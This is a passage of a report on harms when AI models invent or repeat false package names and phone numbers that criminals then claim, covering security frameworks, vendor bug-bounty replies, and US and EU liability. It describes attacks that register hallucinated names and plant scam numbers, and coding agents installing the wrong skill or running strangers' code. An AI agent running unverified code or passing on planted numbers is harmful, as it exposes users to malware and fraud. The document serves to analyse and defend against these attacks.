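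The labels could influence policy. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators address risks from human decisions through training requirements and risks from AI systems through technical standards. A regulator who relied on the label for Incident 731 would therefore consider standards for models, which could help but would overlook the package registries.

### Where security frameworks put the harm

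Security specialists usually start with the attacker when they classify these harms. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Its entry *Publish Hallucinated Entities* (AML.T0060) describes attackers who create something they control, such as a package, website or email address, under a name that a model has invented. *Discover LLM Hallucinations* (AML.T0062) covers the search for such names and warns that different models can produce the same ones. The two entries describe the invented-name form of the harm well and aren't limited to software. Neither covers a scammer who plants a false phone number, because the model then repeats a falsehood instead of inventing one.

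ATLAS also has a case study on huggingface-cli. A copy on an independent website, PromptRiskDB's *ChatGPT Package Hallucination*, classifies the case as an exercise, not an incident. It says the researchers uploaded an empty package, and it describes harm only as a possibility. This is more careful than the AI Incident Database's entry, which lists Alibaba among those harmed. But it repeats the figure of 30,000 downloads without mentioning that automated systems may account for many of them.

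ATLAS covers defences less fully. PromptRiskDB shows none for publishing under an invented name. For the search for names, it lists guidelines that tell the model not to hallucinate, training that discourages hallucination, and limits on how many questions a customer can ask. Such limits would slow down someone who wants thousands of names, but the names that recur most, and so are most useful to an opportunist, take the fewest questions to find. The list doesn't include checking a registry or reserving names.

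OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, classifies these harms by the model's error instead. Its list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models includes *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, which calls misinformation a "core vulnerability" whether or not anyone exploits it. The entry's first example is an attacker who publishes malicious packages under names that coding assistants often invent. Its second is an inaccurate medical chatbot that harms patients without any attacker. The entry also treats users' excessive trust as a related problem.

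Under OWASP's approach, developers should act before a criminal exploits a mistake, which is an advantage. Its advice is general, though, so developers would still need to test each measure in their own products. For example, OWASP recommends retrieval, which backfired in JavaScript when Djire and colleagues tested it.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide to generative AI from the US standards agency, spreads the harm across several of its 12 risks. It classifies the model's false answer as "confabulation", the user's excessive trust as "human-AI configuration", and poor checks on suppliers as "value chain". One grouping suggested in a footnote puts confabulation and value chain under malfunction. It puts human-AI configuration and information security under misuse by humans, so trusting a wrong answer falls in the same group as hacking.

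NIST notes that some risks cut across these groups and lets organisations choose their own groupings. Its information security heading still fits three-party harms poorly, because it covers AI that makes cyberattacks easier and attacks that damage AI systems. In a three-party harm, the AI system keeps working as before and the user suffers the loss. If an organisation gave each risk to a separate team, one team might measure false answers and another might watch for hackers, while nobody checked which of the false names strangers had claimed.

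### Ten replies to one report

Before publishing their study, Spira and colleagues reported their findings to companies and projects responsible for different parts of the chain, and later printed the replies. Cursor and Cline are coding assistants, xAI makes the Grok models, and ClawHub is the skill marketplace for the OpenClaw assistant.

| Recipient | Reply in 2026 | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
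| GitHub | 4 February | Not a security risk | People may create repositories under any free name, and the attack bypasses no GitHub control |
| Cline | 4 March | Will consider changes | Hallucination and prompt injection are risks in any use of language models, and warnings or limits might help |
| Cursor | 23 March | Ineligible | Its programme excludes prompt injection, including requests to download an untrusted repository |
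| Google | 22 April | Filed a bug | The product team will decide whether a fix is necessary |
| OpenAI | 6 May | Out of scope | Its programmes exclude the content of answers unless it has a verifiable security impact on a covered service |
| OpenClaw | 6 May | Out of scope | A trusted user installed the skill, and no security boundary failed |
| Anthropic | 7 May | Out of scope | Its programme excludes hallucinations and dependency hijacking, and other companies make the tested products |
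| xAI | 7 May | Out of scope | Its safety team handles problems with models |
| ClawHub | 16 May | Accepts a supply-chain risk | Claiming a name isn't enough for an attack, because its scans block malicious skills |
| NanoClaw | 23 May | Not a vulnerability | The attack stayed inside the container |

GitHub's reason is sound for its own website. A site where anyone can open an account can't treat every unclaimed name as a flaw, and the error happens elsewhere. Anthropic also has a point about other companies' products, because the developer of a coding assistant can make it search before it downloads anything, while a company that only supplies the model can't.

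The replies from Cursor and OpenClaw fit the study less well. Cursor's reply describes a user who asks for an untrusted repository, but in the study the user asked for a popular project and the assistant got the owner wrong. OpenClaw's reply treats the skill as a trusted user's choice, but the user had asked for a different skill, and the assistant mistakenly extended the user's trust to a stranger.

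ClawHub attributes the wrong identifier to the assistant, OpenClaw, which attributes the installation to the user. Each reply is understandable considering only that project's part of the chain, but together they leave the user responsible for a choice the assistant made.

ClawHub went further than most, saying it was considering reserving risky names, checking new skills for names close to existing ones, and making assistants verify a skill before installing it. Spira and colleagues didn't test ClawHub's claim about scans, but they cite one study in which simple techniques got past such scans and another that found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub. The scans evidently don't stop every malicious skill.

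A bounty programme's reply only partly shows a company's threat model, because the people who answer mainly decide what to pay for. Anthropic and xAI both referred the researchers to separate addresses for model problems. xAI's safety team replied that it was processing reports of this kind, but Anthropic's had not replied by publication. Products can also improve without anyone conceding a vulnerability, as happened with one of the study's coding assistants after an update in early 2026.

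### What the bounty rules cover

The published rules explain most of these replies. The 7 May 2026 version of Anthropic's policy lists hallucinations and dependency hijacking as separate exclusions. The November 2024 version of Microsoft's rules for its Copilot products excludes inaccurate chat answers and flaws that require "extensive or unlikely user actions". Copying an install command from an answer is not an extensive or unlikely action, but the exclusion for inaccurate answers would probably still apply.

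Google's 2023 criteria exclude hallucinations "in your own session". This makes sense when someone coaxes a false statement out of a chatbot, because nobody else sees it. But when a natural error recurs, strangers who ask the same question get the same false answer in their own sessions. In a passage about inputs that reliably trigger errors, the criteria also exclude incorrect output with no "feasible path to Google or user harm", but an invented name that anyone can register provides such a path.

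TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* describes a newer Google programme that still doesn't cover content problems such as hallucinations. Google nevertheless filed a bug after hearing from Spira and colleagues, although it had ruled the Israeli researchers' planted phone numbers out of scope. The difference may be that Google's coding assistant ran a stranger's code while AI search only displayed text, though a false phone number can harm the user just as much.

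OpenAI (2026) comes closest to covering three-party harms. In March it opened a bounty programme for safety problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. The programme accepts cases in which an attacker's text hijacks a user's agent, if the attack works at least 50% of the time. It may also accept other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. OpenAI still told Spira and colleagues that their report fell outside both its safety and security programmes. This may have been partly because none of the assistants they tested was an OpenAI product, though several ran on its models.

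The 50% threshold keeps staff from investigating flukes, but it is poorly suited to an opportunist who waits for victims. Of the eight setups in which Spira and colleagues attacked coding assistants, only one exceeded the threshold, with a success rate of 65%, and the lowest rate was 20%. A 20% rate might discourage an attacker with one chosen target, but if a thousand people make the same request, it means 200 victims.

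### Is a repeatable error a vulnerability?

A vulnerability normally gets an owner, a deadline and a public record, and whoever reports it may get a reward. An error that recurs for many users, that a stranger can exploit, and that the developer knows how to reduce seems to deserve the same treatment. Dependency confusion is a precedent. The registries and build tools that Birsan exploited were working as configured, yet companies treated the result as a security problem and rewarded him for finding it. Those companies had a strong incentive because his code was running on their own networks, but when a model names the wrong package, the victim is usually someone other than the developer.

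There are also good reasons for caution about paying bounties for invented package names. A language model's false answers don't have a specific fix, as a vulnerability usually does. Spracklen and colleagues collected more than 205,000 distinct invented names in one study, and rewarding each one would soon overwhelm a bounty programme. A reported name might also disappear with the next model, or when someone words the question differently. And paying for invented names would encourage people to compile the lists that opportunists want.

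Most of these objections concern the individual false names. They are much weaker if the vulnerability is the assistant's failure to check that something is what the user asked for before downloading and running it. That is one flaw in one product, and it has a known remedy, since wrong addresses were far rarer when the assistant searched first. Developers can measure the improvement without anyone having to publish a list of names.

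The argument is stronger for agents than for chatbots, because an agent's user may never see the name. It also applies to AI search that presents a phone number as a company's without checking whose it is, though nobody has tested the remedy there. For a chatbot with no tools, there may be no check to add, and calling the error a vulnerability would do little more than warn users.

### Could one error produce many victims at once?

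Spira and colleagues call their scenario an "agentic botnet". A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that one person controls, often to extort money or overload websites. In the scenario, many assistants give the same wrong name for a project, and an opportunist claims that name. Each assistant that fetches the opportunist's files adds its user's computer to the network. The opportunist only has to set this up once, however many people ask for the project.

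Here the errors are correlated, so many users get the same wrong answer. NIST warns of a similar effect when many organisations use the same algorithm for decisions such as hiring and lending, because they can all fail together. With package names, even users of different companies' models can share an error, as Churilov's 104 shared names show.

An invented example shows why correlation matters. Suppose that 100,000 users each receive a false name and act on it, and that each name has a 1% chance of belonging to an opportunist. If there are 1,000 names that reach 100 users each, about ten will belong to opportunists, and the total will be fairly steady at around 1,000 victims. If all the users receive the same name, the average is still 1,000, but there is a 99% chance of no victims and a 1% chance of 100,000. Opportunists would also prefer a name that reaches every user, so the chance that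 one of them owns it should be well above 1%.

The evidence for each step differs in strength:

| Step | In tests | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Many assistants get the same false name | Four models chose the same wrong identifier for a popular skill in 38 of 40 trials | People copied one invented command into 237 repositories |
| A stranger claims the name | Researchers claimed names themselves | Strangers registered one of the 104 shared package names in six months |
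| Assistants run the stranger's code | 20–65% of trials with coding assistants and 40–100% with personal assistants | A few unexplained downloads of Eriksen's harmless decoy |
| Many computers fall at once | Not attempted | Spira and colleagues report no case |

The result of 38 out of 40 may also overstate how many real users would be affected. Spira and colleagues conclude that a single registration would intercept 95% of attempts to install this skill, but that figure comes from one way of asking, with newly installed assistants. The genuine skill had 212,000 installations, which would be unlikely if 95% of attempts had always missed it. Many people must have installed it some other way, perhaps by copying the exact command, or before assistants began making this mistake.

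Some incident records do not clearly separate tests from actual harm. OECD's machine-written entry *HalluSquatting Attack Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Spread Botnet Malware* classes the work of Spira and colleagues as an incident on the grounds that "the harm is realized", although the researchers attacked only their own machines. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025) gives the same label to cases in which people reported losing money.

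When thousands of assistants fetch the same files, one attack can reach many users, but it is also easier to stop than many smaller traps that must each be removed. The site that hosts the files can protect all later users by removing one entry, so the damage depends largely on how quickly it acts. Suppose assistants make 10,000 requests a day for a newly popular project and the attack succeeds in 20% of them. The opportunist compromises about 500 computers if the site removes the files after six hours, and about 6,000 if it takes three days. The 20% comes from the lower end of the coding trials, but the number of requests is invented, and Spira and colleagues did not test how quickly GitHub or ClawHub would notice.

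## Liability in common law when a criminal comes between the error and the loss

A company's decision that a false phone number falls outside its bounty programme doesn't settle whether it owes anything to the person who called. In the United States, Canada and other common-law countries, where judges develop much of the law case by case, that is mostly a question of negligence. The scammer's crime doesn't automatically protect the provider, because courts sometimes hold a careless party responsible for a crime that its carelessness made likely. A victim would still face serious obstacles, mainly because the loss is purely financial and because a US statute, Section 230, may protect the provider when an AI answer repeats other people's pages. No victim of a fake support number seems to have tested this against an AI provider yet.

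Suppose an American traveller asks an AI search service for a cruise line's phone number, and it presents a scammer's number as the official one. She pays the scammer $768, the sum Alex Rivlin agreed to pay, and her card company refuses to refund her. To win a negligence claim against the provider, she must show that it owed her a duty of care, that it didn't take reasonable care, that this caused her loss, and that the law compensates losses of that kind. The provider can then raise defences. The details vary by state.

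### Duty

In *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others*, Robertson writes that defendants in nearly all such cases make two arguments: that nobody has a general duty to protect other people from harm, and that the criminal's act replaces the defendant's carelessness as the legal cause. Both reflect the common reaction that the criminal should pay rather than somebody who was merely careless earlier.

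The traveller would reply that the provider didn't just fail to protect her, but gave her the number. *Helen Remsburg, Administratrix Of The Estate Of Amy Lynn Boyer V. Docusearch* (2003), a Supreme Court of New Hampshire case about selling information, supports her. An online information broker had sold a man Amy Boyer's Social Security number and work address, and he drove to her workplace and killed her. The court held that stalking and identity theft are foreseeable enough that a broker must take reasonable care before disclosing such details to a client. It applied an exception for defendants who create "an especial temptation and opportunity for criminal misconduct".

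In the traveller's case, the AI provider gave false information to the victim, whereas Docusearch gave true information to the criminal. Boyer also lost her life rather than money, although the court's concern about identity theft was largely financial. The court was only answering a federal court's questions about the law, so it didn't decide whether Docusearch had been careless.

The provider's best precedent on duty is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Two people ate wild mushrooms after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which were safe, and both needed liver transplants. They argued that the book was a defective product, which would have made the publisher liable even if it had taken every care. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, though its paper and print may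 be. It also held that a publisher has no duty to check a book's accuracy, partly because such a duty could discourage free speech.

*Winter* may not protect an AI provider as well as it protected Putnam, because Putnam neither wrote nor edited the book, while an AI provider's own system composes the answer. The court also distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might be similar to a chart. A phone number resembles a chart more than an essay, because the user just dials it. But treating the number as a product might not help the traveller, since strict product liability generally covers injuries and damaged property, not money paid to a scammer.

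#### A company's own chatbot and a general assistant

The traveller's best precedent for a duty of care in chatbot answers is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, even if they had already travelled. Another page on the airline's website contradicted this. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless false statement that somebody reasonably relies on. It found that the airline owed a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer, and that customers need not check one part of its website against another.

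The provider of a general assistant is in a different position from Air Canada when the assistant answers a question about an airline. Air Canada sets its own refund policy and can easily check what its chatbot tells customers about it. The provider doesn't run the airline, as the user knows, and the user may have paid the provider nothing. Dave Gaudreau's case is closer to *Moffatt* because Meta's chatbot confirmed a false number for Meta's own support, but it also involved a thief, whereas Moffatt bought a ticket from the airline. Hedley's comment on a legal mailing list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), calls the ruling a low-level decision that analyses the problem only superficially.

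Some writers would hold a general assistant's provider to the same standard as Air Canada. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, argue that a company would be liable for inaccurate summaries written by people it hired, so it should also be liable when AI writes them. This argument works well for defamation, where the false statement harms the person it describes, but less well for readers who rely on bad information. In *Winter*, the Ninth Circuit cited a decision that the Wall Street Journal was not liable for inaccurately describing some corporate bonds, even though people presumably wrote that description.

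### Breach

A duty of care requires reasonable precautions, not perfect answers. A well-known test from a 1947 opinion by the American judge Learned Hand compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. In the invented airline example at the start, one wrong number cost callers an average of $9,000 a month. If a check would prevent nearly all of that loss for $1,000 a month, skipping it looks careless. If the check would cost $50,000 a month, or block many genuine numbers that people urgently need, skipping it may be reasonable.

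The harm must also be foreseeable, and published warnings make foreseeability harder to deny. In 2019 the Better Business Bureau warned about voice assistants that dial scammers, and in May 2025 Google listed customer support scams first among current trends. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud* (2025), a machine-written incident entry from August, describes scammers exploiting both Google's and OpenAI's systems to display fake customer service numbers. A company that received the Israeli researchers' report in 2026 would struggle to argue that the next planted number was unforeseeable.

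A Google spokesman responding to a defamation suit also called hallucinations "a known issue" that the company discloses and works to reduce, according to PPC Land (2025). The Canadian musician Ashley MacIsaac, who is suing Google over an AI Overview that called him a sex offender, alleges that the company "knew, or ought to have known" that the feature could return false information, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*.

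The provider might reply that it knew about the general risk but not about this particular number. The New Hampshire decision suggests that general knowledge can create a duty, because the court relied on research about stalking and identity theft, not on anything Docusearch knew about the killer. OpenAI has a stronger version of the provider's argument in a Florida suit over a mass shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company maintains it could not have known what the shooter, a ChatGPT user, was planning. One person's secret plan is much harder to foresee than a scam that companies and consumer groups have warned about for years.

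It may also not matter that no employee saw the number. In a case about scam adverts on Facebook, a federal judge refused to accept that Meta lacked knowledge just because software had done the first check. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) criticises this part of the ruling because the judge never properly considered when a machine can be said to "know" something.

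### Causation and the intervening crime

The traveller must first show that she would probably have avoided the loss without the AI answer. If the same number was at the top of the ordinary search results, the provider can argue that she would have called it anyway. Gaudreau would find this easier to show, because he called only after the chatbot had confirmed the number.

She must then deal with the intervening act, the later crime that may break the causal link. Courts often consult the Restatements of Torts, summaries of American law by a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 448 of the second Restatement, a crime normally breaks the link even if the defendant's carelessness gave the criminal the opportunity, unless the defendant should have realised that somebody was likely to use it.

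The next section of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (2d.)*, § 449, states the point more directly in its heading, "Tortious or Criminal Acts the Probability of Which Makes Actor's Conduct Negligent". If conduct was careless because a crime was likely, the crime doesn't remove liability. The Supreme Court of California has quoted an earlier version of this rule, which covers acts that are "innocent, negligent, intentionally tortious or criminal". A locksmith who carelessly fits a lock that doesn't close can't avoid liability by blaming the burglar, because burglary is the reason to take care with locks.

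This helps the traveller, because the main reason to check a company's number before giving it to a customer is that a scammer may answer. A wrong number that reaches nobody, or a puzzled stranger, does little damage. So if failing to check was careless, it was careless largely because it risked the kind of crime that followed.

The third Restatement makes it even harder for a defendant to avoid liability by blaming a criminal. Section 19 recognises that conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with or permits somebody else's misconduct. Section 34 limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009) illustrates this with a badly made car that stalls on a railway line. In one version a train driver deliberately runs it over, and in another a sinkhole swallows it. Under section 34,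 the carmaker avoids liability in both versions because the event was too unpredictable, and it makes no difference that one of the events was a crime.

#### Enabling torts

The law professor Robert Rabin named this kind of liability in his 1999 essay *Enabling Torts*. In one of his main examples, a woman gave her grandnephew money for a car although she knew he abused drugs or alcohol, had no licence and had failed several driving tests. He drove recklessly and injured a passenger, and the Vermont Supreme Court let the passenger's claim against her go forward. On the enabling view, carelessly making it possible for someone else to cause harm is ordinary negligence.

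Goldberg and Zipursky argue that courts mostly reject this view and that the third Restatement misdescribes the law. Courts have refused to hold banks liable for lending bad drivers money to buy cars, and New York's highest court rejected negligent marketing claims against gun makers. When a thief steals a car left with its key in the ignition and then injures someone, about twice as many states bar claims against the owner as allow them. Goldberg and Zipursky also warn that a general rule could make a fertiliser manufacturer liable to everyone hurt by a terrorist's bomb.

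The AI provider gave false information directly to the victim, whereas the banks and gun makers supplied something that worked as intended to people who misused it. The traveller might therefore do better to base her case on the false statement, as Moffatt did, than on the theory that the provider enabled a thief.

### Loss

The traveller's biggest problem may be that she lost only money. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and many liability rules exclude it because one careless statement can cost many people money. Section 34 and its companion provisions refer to physical harm, so she can cite them only by analogy. In *Winter*, the Ninth Circuit also cited a decision against investors who lost money relying on inaccurate financial publications.

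Negligent misrepresentation is an exception, and Moffatt used it to recover a purely financial loss. American courts usually limit the claim to a fairly small group of people whom the speaker meant to guide, often in a business transaction. Unlike a newspaper article, an AI answer goes only to the person who asked, which makes her look like part of such a group. But the provider answers millions of people, so a court may worry about the unlimited liability that the rule is meant to prevent.

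The victim of a hostile package may have an easier argument if it destroyed their files or damaged a machine, though courts may disagree about whether lost data counts as damaged property.

### The victim's carelessness and disclaimers

If the traveller ignored obvious warning signs, a jury can blame her for part of the loss. Suppose it assigns 60% of the fault to the scammer, 30% to the provider and 10% to her. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, she gets $230.40 from the provider. If the provider also has to cover the missing scammer's share, she gets $691.20. In many states she would get nothing if her share were more than half. If she sues for misrepresentation, she could lose altogether if she relied on the answer unreasonably.

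Pew's browsing data suggest that few people check AI answers, but common behaviour isn't always reasonable. A court would probably expect more caution once the person on the phone asked for gift cards or remote access to a computer. Rivlin would be harder to call careless, because he questioned the fees before he paid.

The provider would also rely on its disclaimers. Google's help pages say that AI responses may include mistakes, according to Search Engine Journal. A general warning like this makes blind trust less reasonable, but the user can't learn from it which number is false or how to find the right one. Consumer NZ argues that Google is responsible for what its AI services tell people, and in June 2026 a German court rejected Google's defence that users can check for themselves. *Moffatt* doesn't settle the matter, because Air Canada relied on terms in its contract but never gave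 the tribunal a copy.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by someone else. If a user posts a scam number on a forum, the victim can sue the scammer but usually not the forum. The protection doesn't cover a company's own content, which includes any information the company is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing.

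Nobody knows how courts will apply this to an AI summary, which puts other people's information into new words. GZERO Media reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that the law would not protect AI-generated content, but a judge's remark at a hearing has no legal force. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), from Crowell & Moring, a law firm that advises businesses, treats summaries as an open question that courts will soon have to answer.

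Two rulings by the same judge on 24 March 2026 suggest that a platform may lose Section 230 protection when its AI tools help write a scammer's advert. In both cases, victims of investment fraud sued Meta over scam adverts on its platforms. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, they complained that Meta's algorithms had spread adverts written by the scammers, and the judge dismissed the claim under Section 230. In *Bouck v. Meta*, they alleged that Meta's AI tools had written some of the false text, and the judge refused to apply Section 230 and let the negligence claim continue. According to Goldman, the judge accepted that the tools needed "inspiration from the scammers" but still considered the language Meta's creation.

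A court may reach a similar conclusion when a company compiles other people's facts. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes a ruling that the data company LiveRamp was a content provider because it had helped create the dossiers on its marketplace. By contrast, a California federal court held in 2024 that a platform does not lose its Section 230 protection by using AI to moderate users' posts.

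Lawyers disagree about whether courts will extend this protection to AI. *Generative AI Will Break the Internet*, a law journal article, predicts that courts will deny it to AI that materially contributes to content, and warns that this will hold back AI services. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer quoted by Fortune (2025), expects courts to stretch the protection as far as they can. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to deny AI the protection, but another senator blocked the bill.

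In August 2026, a federal appeals court held that a company can't immediately appeal when a judge denies it Section 230 protection. A provider that loses this argument early would therefore have more reason to settle with the traveller. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms*, criticises the decision on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

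### Copied and invented numbers

The source of the false number affects several parts of the claim.

| Issue | Number copied from a scammer's page | Number the model invented |
|---|---|---|
| Section 230 | The provider can say the scammer supplied the information | The provider has nobody else to point to |
| Foreseeing the crime | Easy, because scammers plant numbers to catch callers | Hard, because a made-up number rarely belongs to a scammer |
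| Available precaution | Check who owns the number | Give only numbers that have a source |

The two main legal questions, foreseeability and Section 230, therefore favour opposite sides. If the chatbot copied the number, the traveller can easily show that the crime was foreseeable, but Section 230 may block her claim. If the chatbot invented it, *Defamation by chatbot* (Baughman, 2026) argues that Section 230 should not apply, because the false information never existed until the chatbot published it. Baughman's firm represents a plaintiff suing Google, so she has an interest in this view, but it follows from the statute's wording. The provider could then argue that the crime was unforeseeable because it was pure bad luck that a scammer had the number.

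Judging by Seer's survey, most phone-number claims would probably involve copying. But the model can add a falsehood to a number it copies. If a page offers a number for help with bookings and the AI answer calls it the airline's official line, the model added the most damaging part of the answer, so a court that followed *Bouck* might refuse protection.

Section 230 gives the provider little help with invented package names either, but the crime is more foreseeable than with an invented phone number, especially now that researchers have published so many warnings about slopsquatting. A programmer who loses data to a malicious package may therefore have a stronger claim than the traveller, provided the programmer can show that the model recommended it.

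### The suits so far

*Bouck* is the closest reported case, but the victims lost. In June 2026 the judge dismissed their suit because a federal statute bars many state-law claims about false statements in connection with buying securities. Goldman points out that the victims got past Section 230 by blaming Meta for the false statements, and that this same argument turned their case into a securities claim. The statute wouldn't bar a claim by the traveller, who bought no shares.

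Most suits over false AI answers are for defamation, so the claimant is the person the answer describes, not the user who believed it. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck continue his suit against Google over a chatbot's false accusations, but postponed the new questions about AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The radio host Mark Walters lost an earlier suit against OpenAI.

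Other kinds of claim are now appearing. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* describes a suit by a user who relied on an answer, though no criminal came between the advice and the harm. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October 2026.

Someone like the traveller might not sue, because a lawyer would cost far more than $768 and banks refund some victims. AI answers also change from one query to the next, so she may be unable to prove what she saw unless she took a screenshot. A first case may be most likely in a small-claims court, where Moffatt won without a lawyer.

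### Employers, registries and impersonated companies

An employer can be both a victim and a defendant. If a programmer installs a hostile package that a model recommended, and customers' data leaks, the customers will probably sue the employer, which is generally liable for its employees' carelessness at work. The employer could then try to recover the money from the AI provider, but their contract may limit the claim, and a court may expect a company with its own security staff to check packages. If a company's AI agent installed the package without anyone approving it, the company is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the software. Schneier and Sanders argue that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, and *Moffatt* supports that view.

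Package registries and domain registrars are better protected, because they didn't recommend the false name and strangers supply what they host. Reason, an American magazine, gives the example of a neo-Nazi group that posts threats on its website. Under Section 230, the group may end up in court, but not its registrar or hosting service. A victim suing a registry would also have to rely on the enabling theory that many courts reject.

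The case against the impersonated company is usually even weaker, since it neither made the false statement nor helped the scammer. It may have a claim of its own if it loses customers. Wolf River, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google over false AI answers about a supposed lawsuit by the state's attorney general. According to PPC Land, Wolf River says it lost $25 million in sales in 2024, and one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading Google's claims. An airline would find it harder to show that a wrong phone number damaged its reputation.

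Companies can also sue the criminals. Washington Examiner's *Google sues suspected AI scam network* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Google sued an alleged phishing network in China. Google says the network used Gemini, among other tools, and impersonated trusted companies on more than a million scam websites. A company of Google's size can pursue such a case to disrupt the network even if it never collects any money, whereas the traveller would have to find out who answered the phone before suing.

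## Liability under European law and rules on payment fraud

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without victims having to prove that anyone was careless. A criminal's part in the harm doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and destroyed personal data, but not money that a scammer persuades somebody to pay, which excludes most losses from phone scams. A Munich court has held Google responsible for false statements in AI Overviews, but that case concerned a company's reputation. Someone who has paid a scammer will usually have a better chance of recovering the money from their bank.

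### The new product liability law

The Directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states must have matching national laws in force by 9 December. The original wording, "after 9 December", left out products released that day, and the EU corrected it in May 2026. A 1985 directive still governs older products. A chatbot launched in 2025 seems to fall under the old law, but an update that substantially changes it can make it a new product.

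The victim must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect. The rules also cover products supplied free of charge, which matters because many people pay nothing for AI search.

The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024) states in recital 31, one of the numbered explanations that precede the directive's articles, that a warning isn't enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. A notice that AI can make mistakes would therefore not protect a provider by itself. The provider also can't exclude its liability in its terms of use.

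The Directive also helps users who have no record of what an AI system told them. Once a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose the evidence it holds. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. Claimants don't have to explain how an AI system works internally.

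#### When a criminal contributes to the damage

Under Article 13, the manufacturer's liability stays the same when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of "a third party exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability of a product". At common law, by contrast, a victim may have to argue at length that the third party's crime didn't break the causal link.

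The victim's own fault can still reduce or remove the manufacturer's liability. Suppose a court finds that a criminal was 60% to blame for €1,000 of damage, the provider 30% and the victim 10%. The provider would owe €900, because the court would deduct only the victim's share. In an American state where each defendant pays only its own share, the provider would owe the equivalent of €300.

Article 13 helps only after the victim has shown that the product was defective. Under Recital 32, a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective, but several companies have refused to treat a recurring invented name as a vulnerability. Their bug bounty rules wouldn't bind a court. The court would ask what safety the public can expect, and it might well decide that the public can expect a coding agent to check that it has found the right project before running a stranger's code.

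### Is a model's answer a product?

Under Recital 13, AI systems count as products, whether they run on the user's computer or online, but information does not. The recital states that product liability shouldn't cover content such as e-books, media files and "the mere source code of software".

A provider could therefore argue that a false package name or phone number is just information. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument in 2021, under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. The court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The American court in the mushroom encyclopedia case reached much the same result.

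The victim could reply that the newspaper merely printed the columnist's mistake, whereas the AI system produced its own. On this view, the defect is in the software, and the false answer is only a symptom of it. Recital 17 gives this view some support because it treats the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as part of the product, even though traffic data is also information.

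The argument is easier to make against an agent than against a chatbot. Recital 13 explains that software can cause damage "through its execution". If a chatbot displays an install command and the user copies it, the damage comes from running the stranger's package, and the chatbot has only supplied text. If an agent runs the command itself, its own operation helps destroy the files. The new rules don't take effect until 9 December, so no court has yet applied them to either situation.

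### A hobbyist, a company and a caller

Suppose a hobbyist asks a commercial coding agent to build a photo album. The agent installs a hostile package that a criminal published under a name the model invented. The package erases family photos, disables the laptop and copies a banking password. Recovering the photos costs €400 and repairing the laptop €250. The criminal then uses the password to steal €1,500.

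If the agent is a defective product, the Directive covers the €650 for the photos and laptop, though there might be no loss to compensate for the photos if the hobbyist had a free backup. The €1,500 is probably excluded, because Article 6 covers financial losses only if they result from injury, damaged property or destroyed data, and the theft resulted from a copied password. The hobbyist might instead recover that money under data-protection law or the bank's refund rules.

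If the hobbyist also used the laptop for occasional freelance work, the laptop would still qualify, but files used for work would not, even if the hobbyist also used them privately.

| Loss from the hostile package | Hobbyist's claim | Company's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged computer | Covered | Excluded |
| Destroyed files | Covered if not used for work | Excluded |
| Copied passwords or customer records | Outside the Directive | Outside the Directive |
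| Money stolen with a copied password | Probably excluded | Excluded |

A company can't recover any of this under the Directive, because only natural persons (people, not organisations) can claim for their own damage. It would have to rely on its contract with the AI provider or on national law. This gap is large because much of the research on invented package names is about professional programmers.

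If the company's programmer builds the hostile package into an app and the app erases customers' private photos, the customers can claim against the company itself as the app's manufacturer. The company is responsible for defective components that it integrates, and under Article 13 it can't reduce its liability by blaming the criminal who wrote the package.

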